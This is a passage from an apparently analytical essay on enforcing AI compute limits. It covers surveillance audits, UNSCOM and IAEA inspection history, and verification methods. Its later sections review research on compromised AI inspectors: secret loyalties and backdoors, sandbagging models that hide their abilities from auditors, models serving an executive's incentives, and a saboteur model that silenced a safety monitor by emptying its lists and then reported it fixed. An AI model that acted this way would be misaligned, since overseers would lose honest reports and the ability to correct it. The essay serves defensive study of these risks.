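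The same opinion describes searches that the audits had missed. An FBI system had a filter that let staff choose a person who had been in contact with a surveillance target and read that person's communications. Justice Department lawyers eventually concluded that using the filter counted as a search, but by then they had no access to records that would show whether past searches had been lawful. The FBI switched the filter off. The Brennan Center says the true number of searches for 2024 is therefore probably unknowable. A year later the court renewed the program again, but the judge raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the National Security Agency and other agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026).

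An AI enforcement system could make this problem worse. The American audits check people's decisions to search for someone. If an AI system read everything all the time, there might be no separate search for a supervisor to approve or an auditor to count. A better safeguard might be to log all information the AI passed to a person, along with the reason, and let an outside body read the log.

Promises to delete data need checking too. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found that a coding error in a 2020 software update had caused the FBI to keep about 72 million items from Section 702 and other surveillance past their deletion deadline. Staff opened 130,514 of them after the deadline, and the FBI passed on information from them 193 times. An AI inspector that was supposed to delete a company's secrets could keep them because of a similar error.

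Section 702 also had an expiry date, one of the safeguards Carlsmith suggests for AI enforcement. The law lapsed on June 12, 2026, but the surveillance continued because the court had approved another year of it in March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that, by the Brennan Center's calculation, it can continue until March 17, 2027. In November, some members of Congress were trying to renew the law through the annual defense bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). An expiry provision for AI enforcement would need to stop the collection itself and specify what happens to the data.

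This is a much stronger warning about the messages and records that enforcers would gather to monitor research than about chip readings. It doesn't show that an agency would misuse those readings in the same way, since nobody can find a protester by looking at a data center's workload.

### Evidence on how little would be enough

Governments could find out how much they need to collect before they build a system that collects everything. A census of AI chips would be a good start. Officials could compare manufacturers' sales with the chips they find at declared sites and estimate how many are missing. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every 8 months, reducing a hidden project's share of compute from 10 percent to 1 percent delays it by another 27 months. Better records of where chips go might therefore do as much good as reading researchers' mail, with much less intrusion.

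It would also help to know how much algorithmic progress depends on large experiments. Researchers could test whether a team with a few hundred chips could have found the most important recent advances and shown that they worked at full scale. If such a team could rarely do so, enforcers could concentrate on chips and mostly leave researchers alone. If it often could, compute limits would delay AI development less, and supporters of a long halt would have to say what else they were willing to monitor.

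Monitoring methods should be tested in trials. One team could try to hide a forbidden training run among ordinary work while inspectors looked for it with telemetry alone. The inspectors could then try again with power readings, then with access to code, and then with staff interviews. If they caught no more violations with access to code than with telemetry and power readings, a government would have no good reason to demand that access. The trials should also count false positives, because a method could catch every violator and still wrongly accuse many companies.

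Trials like these could not prove that no secret project exists, because an inspector who finds nothing cannot tell whether a project is absent or well hidden. Officials could always cite that uncertainty as a reason to collect more information. Legislators would have to decide in advance what chance of missing a project they would accept, and for how long.

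## Whether inspection can be kept from becoming espionage

Inspectors may see more than they need to, whatever risk of missing a project legislators accept. A country that lets foreign inspectors into its data centers could lose commercial and military secrets, so it has a reason to keep them out even if it is obeying the limits. The United Nations faced this problem in Iraq in the 1990s, when weapons inspectors came to depend on intelligence agencies that had their own interests there.

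### How UNSCOM came to rely on spies

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with the nuclear program. Inspectors had the right to enter any site at any time, and economic sanctions would continue until the weapons were gone.

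Iraq was supposed to declare its weapons but hid many of them. Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999), an American television documentary, describes how UNSCOM inspectors waited outside the agriculture ministry in 1992 while crowds attacked their cars and the Security Council did nothing. The inspectors left after someone tried to stab one of them. UNSCOM then decided to work more like an intelligence agency.

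UNSCOM had no intelligence staff of its own, so it borrowed staff from governments. According to TIME, the United States lent a U-2 spy plane and its crew, and at least 40 other countries helped in some way. Scott Ritter, an inspector who had been a US Marine intelligence officer, took U-2 photographs to Israel, where analysts added what they knew about the buildings in them. In return, Israel got to see American imagery, so UNSCOM was already giving intelligence as well as receiving it.

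In August 1995 one of Saddam Hussein's sons-in-law defected and revealed that the security forces guarding Saddam were also hiding the weapons. They used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs, so anyone listening for signs of hidden weapons would also hear about Saddam's protection. In 1996 UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, let inspectors carry radio scanners into Iraq. Britain, Israel and the United States decoded the recordings. Ekeus warned members of the Security Council in early 1997 that the eavesdropping might also help someone track Saddam.

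In March 1998 the United States replaced the scanners with automatic devices that sent the signals to its National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA chose what to pass on, and only UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy could see it. UNSCOM could no longer tell for itself what the operation was collecting.

### What came out in 1999

The United States confirmed the radio intercepts in January 1999, after newspapers had reported them. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that American officials at first called the intelligence a byproduct of the inspectors' work. In a Washington Post article reproduced in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, officials said the United States had given UNSCOM everything relevant to its work and kept the rest, including material that might help destabilize Saddam, though they said that material had been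 of little use. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that officials defended the help by saying UNSCOM had asked for it and UN resolutions called for it. One intelligence official suggested to TIME that they could not be expected to ignore something interesting they heard.

A separate operation was more troubling, but the United States never confirmed it in such detail. In 1996 UNSCOM wanted live pictures from its cameras at Iraqi weapons sites, so that inspectors would not have to drive out to collect the tapes. American technicians installed the radio equipment. In March 1999 the Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, reported that the technicians had hidden antennas in it to intercept microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* points out that, unlike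 the radio intercepts, this operation was unknown to UNSCOM and had nothing to do with banned weapons.

CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quotes a White House spokesman saying that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but the spokesman would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been left uninformed. Ekeus told Frontline that whoever ordered the operation had shown "a fatal lack of judgment". Butler said only that it would have been wrong if it had happened.

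Ritter, who had resigned in August 1998, went further and alleged that the United States had taken over UNSCOM's whole intelligence program. His book also claimed that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organized the attempt. According to CBS News, the New York Times noted that Ritter did not provide proof of all his book's claims.

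Ritter also believed that the United States had used his team's discoveries to choose bombing targets in December 1998, because the bombs hit buildings he thought only his team had known about. Butler doubted it, since the Pentagon had many other sources. American officials admitted to TIME that the radio intercepts had picked up information that could help identify targets, but called it only moderately useful. Ritter's suspicion was therefore reasonable, even if nobody outside the US government could prove it.

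The spying was only one reason the inspections ended. Iraq had banned them in August 1998, and UNSCOM's staff left in December, just before American and British airstrikes. David Kay, a former inspector, told Frontline that Iraq had undermined UNSCOM and that Ritter was shifting attention away from this. But the disclosures made it much harder to send UNSCOM back, and the Security Council replaced it at the end of 1999.

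### What the UN panel recommended

A UN panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim had already suggested how a new inspectorate should work. Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, sets out several protections:

- Intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors, although the two could talk to clarify it.
- The UN should employ inspectors directly where possible, and rely less on staff whom governments lend for free.
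- The inspectorate should have its own means of buying monitoring technology, and qualified people should maintain it.
- A commission of experts and diplomats should consider Iraq's complaints about how inspectors behaved.
- Nobody should use the monitoring for purposes outside the Security Council's resolutions.

Independent equipment would probably have done the most to prevent the hidden antennas, because a rule about sharing intelligence cannot stop an operation that the inspectors don't know about. The panel expected the new system to be more intrusive than the old one, and did not think inspectors had to see less to be more trustworthy.

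Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, promised that intelligence would flow only from governments to inspectors, according to the Arms Control Association. The Institute for Science and International Security called this restriction shortsighted, because inspectors need feedback on what they find and controlled sharing had led to many of the best inspections of the 1990s. For example, an inspector who finds an unfamiliar machine may need to describe it to the only government that can identify it. Blix's inspectors worked in Iraq for less than four months before the 2003 invasion, so the rule was tested only briefly.

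An international AI inspectorate would be tempted to borrow staff and equipment for the same reasons. Ritter noted that the UN had no center for interpreting spy-plane photographs that UNSCOM could call. So few people work on ways to check data centers without exposing private information that an inspectorate in a hurry would probably have to get its experts from AI companies or from the governments it would inspect.

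### Iran and the IAEA

Inspections can also help an attacker even when nobody uses them to spy. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents member states, found that Iran had broken its agreement to let the agency check its nuclear material. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined the attack.

Iran says the agency's report was politically motivated and encouraged the attacks. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* quotes Iran's foreign minister as calling the agency and its head, Rafael Grossi, "fully responsible". In June 2025 Iranian state media also accused the agency of giving Israel the names of nuclear scientists. Doing so would be espionage in the ordinary sense, but the state media offered no evidence that outsiders could check.

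The evidence for Iran's complaint about the report is mostly the timing. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, cites reports that Israel timed its strikes to follow the Board's finding and used the finding to justify them. Alvira adds that such a finding does not prove a country has a secret weapons program. The Board's decision was also political, since the United States and three European countries proposed it and the vote was not unanimous.

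But RUSI points out that the agency's technical staff, who wrote the report, had raised the same concerns for years under several directors. They had also found no credible indication of an ongoing, undeclared, organized nuclear program. Israel said it had acted on its own intelligence. This suggests that governments may have exploited the inspectors' findings, but not that the inspectors were spying.

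The agency responds that Iran still has to let it in. Grossi condemned the attacks, offered to send safety experts, and told the Security Council in October 2026 that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). By then, nuclear sites had been hit again in the war that began in February.

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025. It has not let inspectors into the bombed nuclear sites since the first strikes (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*).

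In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that the current security situation made even talks about resuming inspections impossible, according to News.at's *Iran lehnt Vorschlag für Gespräche zu Atominspektionen ab* (2026). PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador accused its critics of blaming the victim instead of the aggressor.

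Other countries may conclude that openness makes an attack on them more likely. The MIRI draft would have each government register its large chip clusters, and an attacker could use that register as a list of targets. An AI system's finding that a site had probably broken a limit could also become a reason to attack it, even if the finding was wrong.

### Vaynman's trade-off

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2019), explains why a country might refuse inspections even if it has nothing forbidden to hide. In their account, the inspected country has to reveal enough to show that it is complying, but not so much that the other side would gain by attacking it or building more weapons. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, there is no agreement.

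Their model has one country that could secretly arm and another that tries to detect it. Leaving out the discount for future gains, the first country will keep an agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance of detecting an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for complying, G is what the cheater gains by succeeding, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is what a cheater can expect to lose, because the agreement collapses if the effort is detected or succeeds, and the right side is what cheating is worth.

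Suppose S is 5, G is 30 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, inspectors need at least a 33 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success rises to 15 percent and nothing else changes, the minimum rises to 65 percent. AI that speeds up AI research could raise the chance of success, so countries might need more intrusive inspections just as their secrets became more valuable.

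There is also a maximum level of access. More access raises τ, but it also improves the inspecting country's prospects in a conflict, and beyond the maximum that country would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. An agreement is possible only if the access needed to deter cheating is below this maximum. Coe and Vaynman find that if access didn't improve the inspecting country's prospects in a conflict, the two countries could always agree, however tempting it was to cheat.

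Coe and Vaynman think the trade-off explains much of what happened in Iraq. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Most of the visits it obstructed were to Saddam's palaces and security offices, where inspectors could learn things that would help overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, inspections could have satisfied the United States and prevented the 2003 war. This is probably too confident, since a US government that wanted Saddam gone might not have accepted the inspectors' findings. But the Iraqi case is still a good reason not to treat a refusal as proof of cheating. The MIRI draft comes close to doing so when it requires a site's chips to be switched off if inspectors are not sure enough about them.

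Countries have found ways to avoid the trade-off. Between the world wars, they limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could easily see a large ship being built. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, partly because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain also feared that inspectors would discover how weak its defenses were.

When the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating the 1987 treaty that banned their intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. American officials devised a sensor for the exit of a missile factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Either country could still have hidden some violations, but both judged the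 remaining risk acceptable.

### What an inspector could take from a data center

A data center is a harder case than that factory. At the suspected site in the opening example, inspectors want to know only what the chips are doing, but the same servers may hold the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. The company's records may also show which military units use the model and what they ask it to do. All of this could be valuable to a rival even if the company had broken no rule.

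*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) proposes three questions for judging how a new technology affects this problem: how much one country can observe without the other's help, whether inspectors can demonstrate control over the information they collect, and how the technology affects concealment.

Whether unilateral monitoring can avoid becoming espionage depends on what the rule bans. Satellite images can show a large data center under construction and may show how much cooling it has, but they cannot show what its chips are computing. Countries could therefore enforce a ban on new large data centers, much as they enforced limits on battleships, while revealing few secrets. Enforcing a ban on certain training runs inside permitted data centers would require them to reveal much more. AI may help agencies interpret satellite images and intercepted messages, but it would still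 be espionage for an agency to look inside a rival's data center without permission.

Information is hard to control because digital files are easy to copy. A country can search an inspector's bag for documents but not the inspector's memory, and it may not notice that a monitoring device has recorded something extra. UNSCOM's cameras had a legitimate purpose, and the hidden antennas worked because they were built into the same equipment. A country would need to be able to examine any device that inspectors brought, down to the chips, and the inspectors would need to know that the country had not altered the device in the process.

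AI also makes some violations easier to conceal. A company could split a training run among several sites or disguise it as work for customers, and use AI to produce convincing records. Inspectors would then need to look more closely, which would expose more secrets. Similarly, countries have struggled to agree on limits for drones and cyberweapons because these are hard to distinguish from civilian technology and inspectors would learn about many other things.

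### Proving something without revealing it

The technical reply is that inspectors can learn whether a country is complying without seeing its secrets. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do this with physical objects, so that inspectors could confirm that a warhead awaiting destruction is genuine without seeing its design, which the owner must keep secret.

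The method compares the warhead with another that both sides accept as genuine. The owner secretly loads detectors with the reverse of the pattern that neutrons would make after passing through a genuine warhead. If the two warheads match, the neutrons cancel the hidden pattern and the detectors show only a uniform count. Any difference between the warheads makes the count uneven. The inspectors choose at random which detectors to use on which warhead, so an owner who loads some of them falsely is likely to be caught. Two years later, a team led by Princeton researchers made the method work with patterns of metal cubes. No arms treaty has included it.

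The precedent shows that verification without disclosure is possible, but a data center has no equivalent of the genuine warhead to serve as a reference. Permitted computing includes millions of different tasks, so inspectors cannot check a site by comparing it with an approved example. Even a mathematical proof that a declared training run followed the rules would not show that the remaining chips were idle. Inspectors would still have to know how many chips there were and account for everything those chips ran.

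One way to keep inspection from becoming espionage is to record all the work but check only a small part of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes monitoring devices that attach to AI chips or their network cables. Inspectors could pick random pieces of the recorded work, rerun them in a secure room and see whether the results matched what the company had declared. If 1 percent of the work were forbidden, 300 random checks would have about a 95 percent chance of including some of it. Inspectors would therefore not need to see most of a company's work, provided the record was complete and the company couldn't alter it.

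Secure hardware could protect the pieces that inspectors did check. In confidential computing, a processor encrypts the data it is working on and issues a signed certificate showing which program it ran. Nvidia has sold AI chips with this feature since the H100. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that used secure hardware to run safety tests on Llama 3.1, a model anyone can download. The aim is to keep the developer's model secret from the auditor and the auditor's test questions secret from the developer.

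This hardware works best against outsiders, but an inspectorate must also guard against the data center's owner. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment and physical access to a server, they extracted secret keys from recent Intel processors and could use them to forge certificates. A government hiding a forbidden training run could spend far more. Cameras and tamper-evident seals could make such an attack harder, but they would bring back some of the physical inspection that the hardware was meant to replace. China might also distrust certificates that depended on American companies' keys, which is one reason to consider shared custody of the keys.

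### An inspector that can give only one answer

Carlsmith's idea of an AI inspector that forgets what it has read would go further. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2025) propose a general version in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography*. An AI model that both parties trust would read their private data, be strictly limited in what it could output, and keep no memory afterwards. Unlike a mathematical proof, it could deal with vague questions, such as whether a research project was mainly about making AI more capable.

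For a data center, both countries would first agree on the inspection software and the exact rule it would check. The software would run on a sealed computer at the site with no outside connection. It would read the code, training records and samples of recorded work, then report "compliant" or "not compliant" at a fixed time. The site's owner could then destroy the computer's memory while inspectors watched.

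Limiting the inspector to yes-or-no answers would protect a model's weights extremely well. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, contains 8 trillion bits of information, and each answer contains only one. An inspector secretly programmed to leak the weights through one answer a day would need about 22 billion years. But much smaller secrets, such as the settings of a new training method, could leak quickly. If a rival could choose a new question each time, 20 answers could be enough to identify one possibility out of a million. The countries would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone could ask them.

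A one-word answer is also hard to check. GPT-6.2 Astra often failed to notice safety violations in the British tests, which suggests that an inspector using current models would miss some forbidden work. The site's owner could make this worse by leaving out records or planting text to mislead the inspector. If the inspector wrongly reported a violation, the only explanation might have been in the memory that was erased. Keeping a sealed copy for an appeal would help, but somebody could steal it. Both countries would also need to know that nobody had tampered with the inspector before it arrived.

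Parts of this system already exist, but it would be misleading to treat them as a working inspectorate.

| Method | What people have built | What is still only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge comparison | A laboratory system tested on metal cubes | Checking real warheads under a treaty |
| Secure hardware | Commercial chips and a prototype for private safety tests | Reliable protection against a government that owns the data center |
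| Recording and rerunning work | Methods for rerunning and comparing AI computations | Tamper-resistant monitoring across a rival's data centers |
| AI inspector with a one-word answer | Models that can review code and records, with serious errors | A sealed inspector that rival governments both trust |

Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually combine six largely independent methods, including whistleblower programs, so that the failure of one would not ruin the whole system. But they say many technologies still need to be built or tested against determined attackers, and that the methods would need safeguards against abuse and concentration of power. Governments could start by testing the inspector on their own data centers. One team would try to hide a forbidden run, and another would try to extract a planted secret through the inspector's answers.

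Iran's problem would remain even if an inspector leaked nothing, because its presence would confirm where an important data center was, and a report of "not compliant" could still lead to an attack. RUSI suggests that international law could give special protection to nuclear sites under inspection, though this would make it harder to use force against an imminent threat. An AI agreement could similarly forbid attacks on any data center that was open to inspectors and had not failed an inspection. Countries would have a clearer reason to let inspectors in, but only if they believed the strongest members would obey the rule.

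## Whose orders the enforcing AI systems would follow

A government would not feel safe opening its data centers to an AI inspector it thought was working for a rival. Sealing the inspector inside a site can stop it from leaking secrets, but doesn't show that it applies the same standard to everyone. The model might favor one side because its operator openly told it to, because somebody tampered with it, or because its training went wrong.

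### Four kinds of compromised inspector

If the enforcement system in the opening example openly obeyed the agency's director, it would close the case, accuse the director's critics, or hand over whatever it had read in their records whenever the director told it to. But the director would have to give an order, which would probably be logged, so a court or a journalist could find out. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper from a 2026 machine learning conference, suggests that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be enough to deal with open loyalties, but that hidden ones need technical defenses.

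AI systems may also favor the official they work for without being ordered to. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models that worked inside an organization and reported to a human supervisor. The models acted in ways that served the chief executive's personal incentives, even at the organization's expense. An agency's director might therefore get a convenient finding about a friend's company without asking for it, and investigators would have no order to discover. This is a good reason not to tell an enforcement system which official it works for.

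A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when a particular signal is present. A system with a backdoor might judge sites normally but clear any company whose records contain a certain phrase.

Forethought's report on coups also warns about secret loyalties, which an AI system could act on without a signal. A system secretly loyal to one company could favor it in its findings and pass on what it saw in competitors' data centers. Where the evidence is as ambiguous as in the opening example, a biased finding would not look strange by itself.

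A misaligned system would not follow anyone's orders. It might hide its own mistakes to avoid being replaced, or overlook a project that was building more systems like it. In simulations with models from six developers, Anthropic (2026) distinguishes "harmful compliance", where a model carries out a user's harmful request, from "agentic misalignment", where it pursues motives of its own. The two need different remedies, because making a system more obedient to its operator would protect against misalignment but make a corrupt operator more dangerous.

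Some evidence about misalignment is reassuring, but it is getting old. The UK AI Security Institute gave several models chances to sabotage safety research and found that none did, although Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused certain tasks. Those models are much weaker than today's, and the attack on Hugging Face came after these tests.

### What an attacker would gain

An enforcement body would probably run thousands of copies of one AI model, so tampering with that model once could affect every inspection. Bribing a human inspector, by comparison, could protect only the sites that inspector visited. Someone who tampered with the model could hide a forbidden project, get rivals shut down and read records from every data center the system watched, including some used by militaries.

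Some attacks don't require a government's resources. *AI Integrity*, a 2026 report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how a lone security researcher put a backdoor into the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025. The backdoor let users get around the model's safety rules, a much simpler task than making a model serve one company across thousands of different cases. But according to the report, states and company insiders are likely to be capable of more.

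### Narrow and broad loyalties

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, also from 2026, classifies loyalties by how widely they activate and how freely the system chooses its actions. An enforcement system could have any of these combinations:

| | Takes a fixed action | Chooses its own actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts only on a signal** | Clears any site whose file contains a certain phrase | Sees the phrase, then protects that site however it can |
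| **Always looks for chances to act** | Understates one company's compute in every report | Considers in every case how to help the actor it serves |

If a secretly loyal AI system only takes a fixed action when it receives a signal, its loyalty is hard to find by testing, but the system can do only what its maker planned. A system that always looked for chances to act on its loyalty and chose its own actions could adapt to a new rule or a new director, but it would leave more evidence because it would act more often. IAPS thinks current models are not yet capable of this kind of scheming but may be soon.

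According to the research agenda, small test models with narrow loyalties have already passed outside audits, and attackers can also compromise monitoring systems. The agenda proposes testing whether current methods can produce broader loyalties and whether existing defenses would catch them. It also calls for work on protecting monitors and on removing a loyalty without knowing what triggers it. One reader objected that this research could help attackers. An author replied that researchers could publish what they learned from their test models without explaining how they made those models.

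### When Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk

In July 2025, just after Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, people noticed that the widely used model was deferring to Musk. Jeremy Howard, whose case against licensing appeared earlier, asked it about Israel and Palestine, and 54 of its 64 citations referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). TechCrunch found the same behavior on other controversial subjects. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed that Grok also consulted Musk's views when journalists asked it whether people should colonize Mars.

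xAI had not told Grok to do this in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation. When a user asked what it thought, Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions. But it knew that xAI had built it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI said that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the model, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025). It also added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis instead of Musk's stated beliefs.

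If xAI's explanation is right, nobody intended Grok's behavior, so it was not a secret loyalty. But an enforcement system that knew which company had built it might look up that company's position before deciding whether the company had broken a limit. People noticed Grok's behavior within days because anyone could use the model and see what it was searching for. An enforcement system would have few outside users, and its operator might keep its reasoning classified. Anyone who controlled its system prompt could also delete a correction like the one xAI made.

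### What blind audits have caught

An enforcement body could hire auditors to look for hidden behavior in a model before using it. Researchers test how well such audits work by deliberately building flawed models and challenging auditors to find the flaws.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game with a model that secretly aimed to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams tried to discover this aim, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* then repeated the game with AI auditors. A single agent found the aim 13 percent of the time, and pooling the work of many agents raised this to 42 percent. The most useful tools searched the model's training data and examined its internal workings, which an outside auditor might not be allowed to do.

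Auditors have done better when models made no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor at Anthropic five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. With help from an AI agent, the auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. In its own report, the agent identified only one saboteur, because the clearest evidence got lost among about 2,100 test conversations.

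In one of those conversations, the auditors' agent asked a saboteur to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model stopped the crashes by emptying the monitor's lists of things to look for, then reported that the monitor was working again. An enforcement body that let its AI maintain its own monitoring software could have the same problem. It might not notice for a long time, since a working monitor would also find no violations if everyone were obeying the rules.

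The results were much worse in Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where some models hid their abilities. An AI inspector that did this could deliberately miss violations and seem merely mediocre. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one of five models correctly. They missed one of the two models that were hiding their abilities and accused all three that were not, partly because those three had odd but harmless habits. If the models had been inspectors, an agency that trusted this audit would have rejected three sound ones and kept a compromised one. After another 80 hours, in which the auditors could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

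The same study found this behavior easier to remove than to detect. Training on a single correct example restored the full abilities of every model that was hiding them. It sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement did not reliably show which models had been hiding abilities. An agency might therefore do better to retrain every inspector than to work out which ones need it. But Taylor and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to fix than models that hide their abilities for reasons of their own.

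*AuditBench* has a larger set of test cases, with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One behavior is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator gets ten guesses at each model's behavior and succeeds if any is right. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time when it could only talk to the model, and 58.0 percent with the best additional tool. Its average success rate across all tools was 22.2 percent for the group of models that was hardest to audit. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger one would probably do better. But a real agency could not act on a list of ten guesses, nine of which might be wrong.

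### What newer tools can find

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that gets models to describe their own hidden behavior. It raised the investigator's success rate on *AuditBench* to 59 percent. When the researchers tried it on a copy of the model from Marks's game, the model reported 16 of its 52 bad habits but never the aim behind them. An enforcement agency might likewise learn that its AI inspector was lenient about certain kinds of evidence without learning whom the leniency was meant to help.

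In Kane, Jiao and colleagues' *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), auditors train a small part of a model on blatant examples of a behavior they suspect it has. A model that already has the behavior picks it up faster than a clean model does. The method distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from a clean one. Auditors didn't need to know what triggered the behavior, but they had to guess roughly what the behavior was. The model that favored Russia was not among the seven, and nobody has yet tested the method in a realistic audit.

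Auditors can also use probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), most probes scored above 0.90 on the largest models. Given one deceptive and one honest answer, such a probe would rate the deceptive one as more suspicious more than 90 percent of the time. But an agency would have to judge answers one at a time. If a probe's ratings for honest and deceptive answers followed bell curves of equal width, a probe that scored 0.90 and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest answers would catch only about 30 percent of deceptive ones. Probes like this could help an agency decide what to investigate, but would not be enough to clear an inspector.

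### Do defenders have the advantage?

Dave Banerjee, who researches how to protect AI systems from tampering, argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment because a secret loyalty has to benefit someone, and there are few plausible suspects. He counts about 25 high-priority suspects, mostly company leaders and senior officials, or 500 to 2,000 people if technical staff with access to training are included. Auditors can test a model for loyalty to each of them, but they can't list every goal a misaligned model might have.

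Other advantages come from the fact that someone has to carry out the attack:

- An attacker would probably need help from AI research assistants and would have to explain in plain language what they should do. A company could look for this in its staff's requests, even if it could no longer follow everything its AI did.
- Investigators who caught an attacker could have that person fired or prosecuted. Misalignment can return each time a company trains a new model.
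- One attacker is unlikely to compromise every AI company, so models from different companies could check each other. Misalignment is more likely to affect them all.

Banerjee also suggests that defenders could learn what tampering looks like by building compromised models themselves, but calls this a weak claim.

A short list of suspects would be especially useful to an enforcement body, because the regulated companies and member governments would clearly be on it. Auditors could give the system the same chip records several times, changing only the name of the site's owner. Suppose the system flagged 5 percent of innocent sites, but 8 percent when a particular company was named as the owner. Auditors would need to run about 1,050 test files under each name to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Running these tests would be easy for AI,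 but they could miss a backdoor that none of the files triggered.

A similar comparison has already revealed a difference in Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, a model that companies can use. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports that it wrote more vulnerable code for an American organization than for a Chinese one. Its code was 19 percent more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defense contractor. The difference alone doesn't show intent, but an enforcement body should reject an inspector that treats countries differently, whether or not anyone meant it to.

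Banerjee nevertheless expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk within a few years, and worries most about company leaders and states. Senior executives have access to the systems that train models, may be able to bypass security and monitoring, and will be among the last people AI replaces. States will probably have secret helpers inside leading AI companies by the time AI can do most AI research. Banerjee also thinks one company will probably pull far ahead of the others, which would leave nobody able to check its models properly.

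Enforcement would weaken some of the defenders' advantages. Strict limits might leave only a few companies able to supply a good inspector, and they would have reasons to make false accusations about each other's models. Catching the attacker would also achieve little if the attacker ran the agency or led a government strong enough to ignore the finding.

### Protecting the training process

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommends that companies have their models audited, keep tamper-proof records of everything that goes into training them, and prevent anyone from replacing an approved model with another. Forethought suspects that companies now rely on audits alone. If so, an attacker could simply replace a sound model with a different one after auditors approved it. An enforcement body could publish a digital fingerprint of the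 approved model so that each data center could check that it was dealing with the same one. The fingerprint would also have to cover the system prompt.

Training records would give auditors much more information. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, developed a method that uses both a model and the data from its latest round of training. It detected the hidden behavior in all seven of their test cases, but seven is a small number, and an enforcement model would have a much larger training history. A supplier would also have to show that history to somebody, even though it might contain the company's most valuable secrets. Nobody can create reliable records afterwards, so suppliers would have to start keeping them before anyone commissioned an enforcement system.

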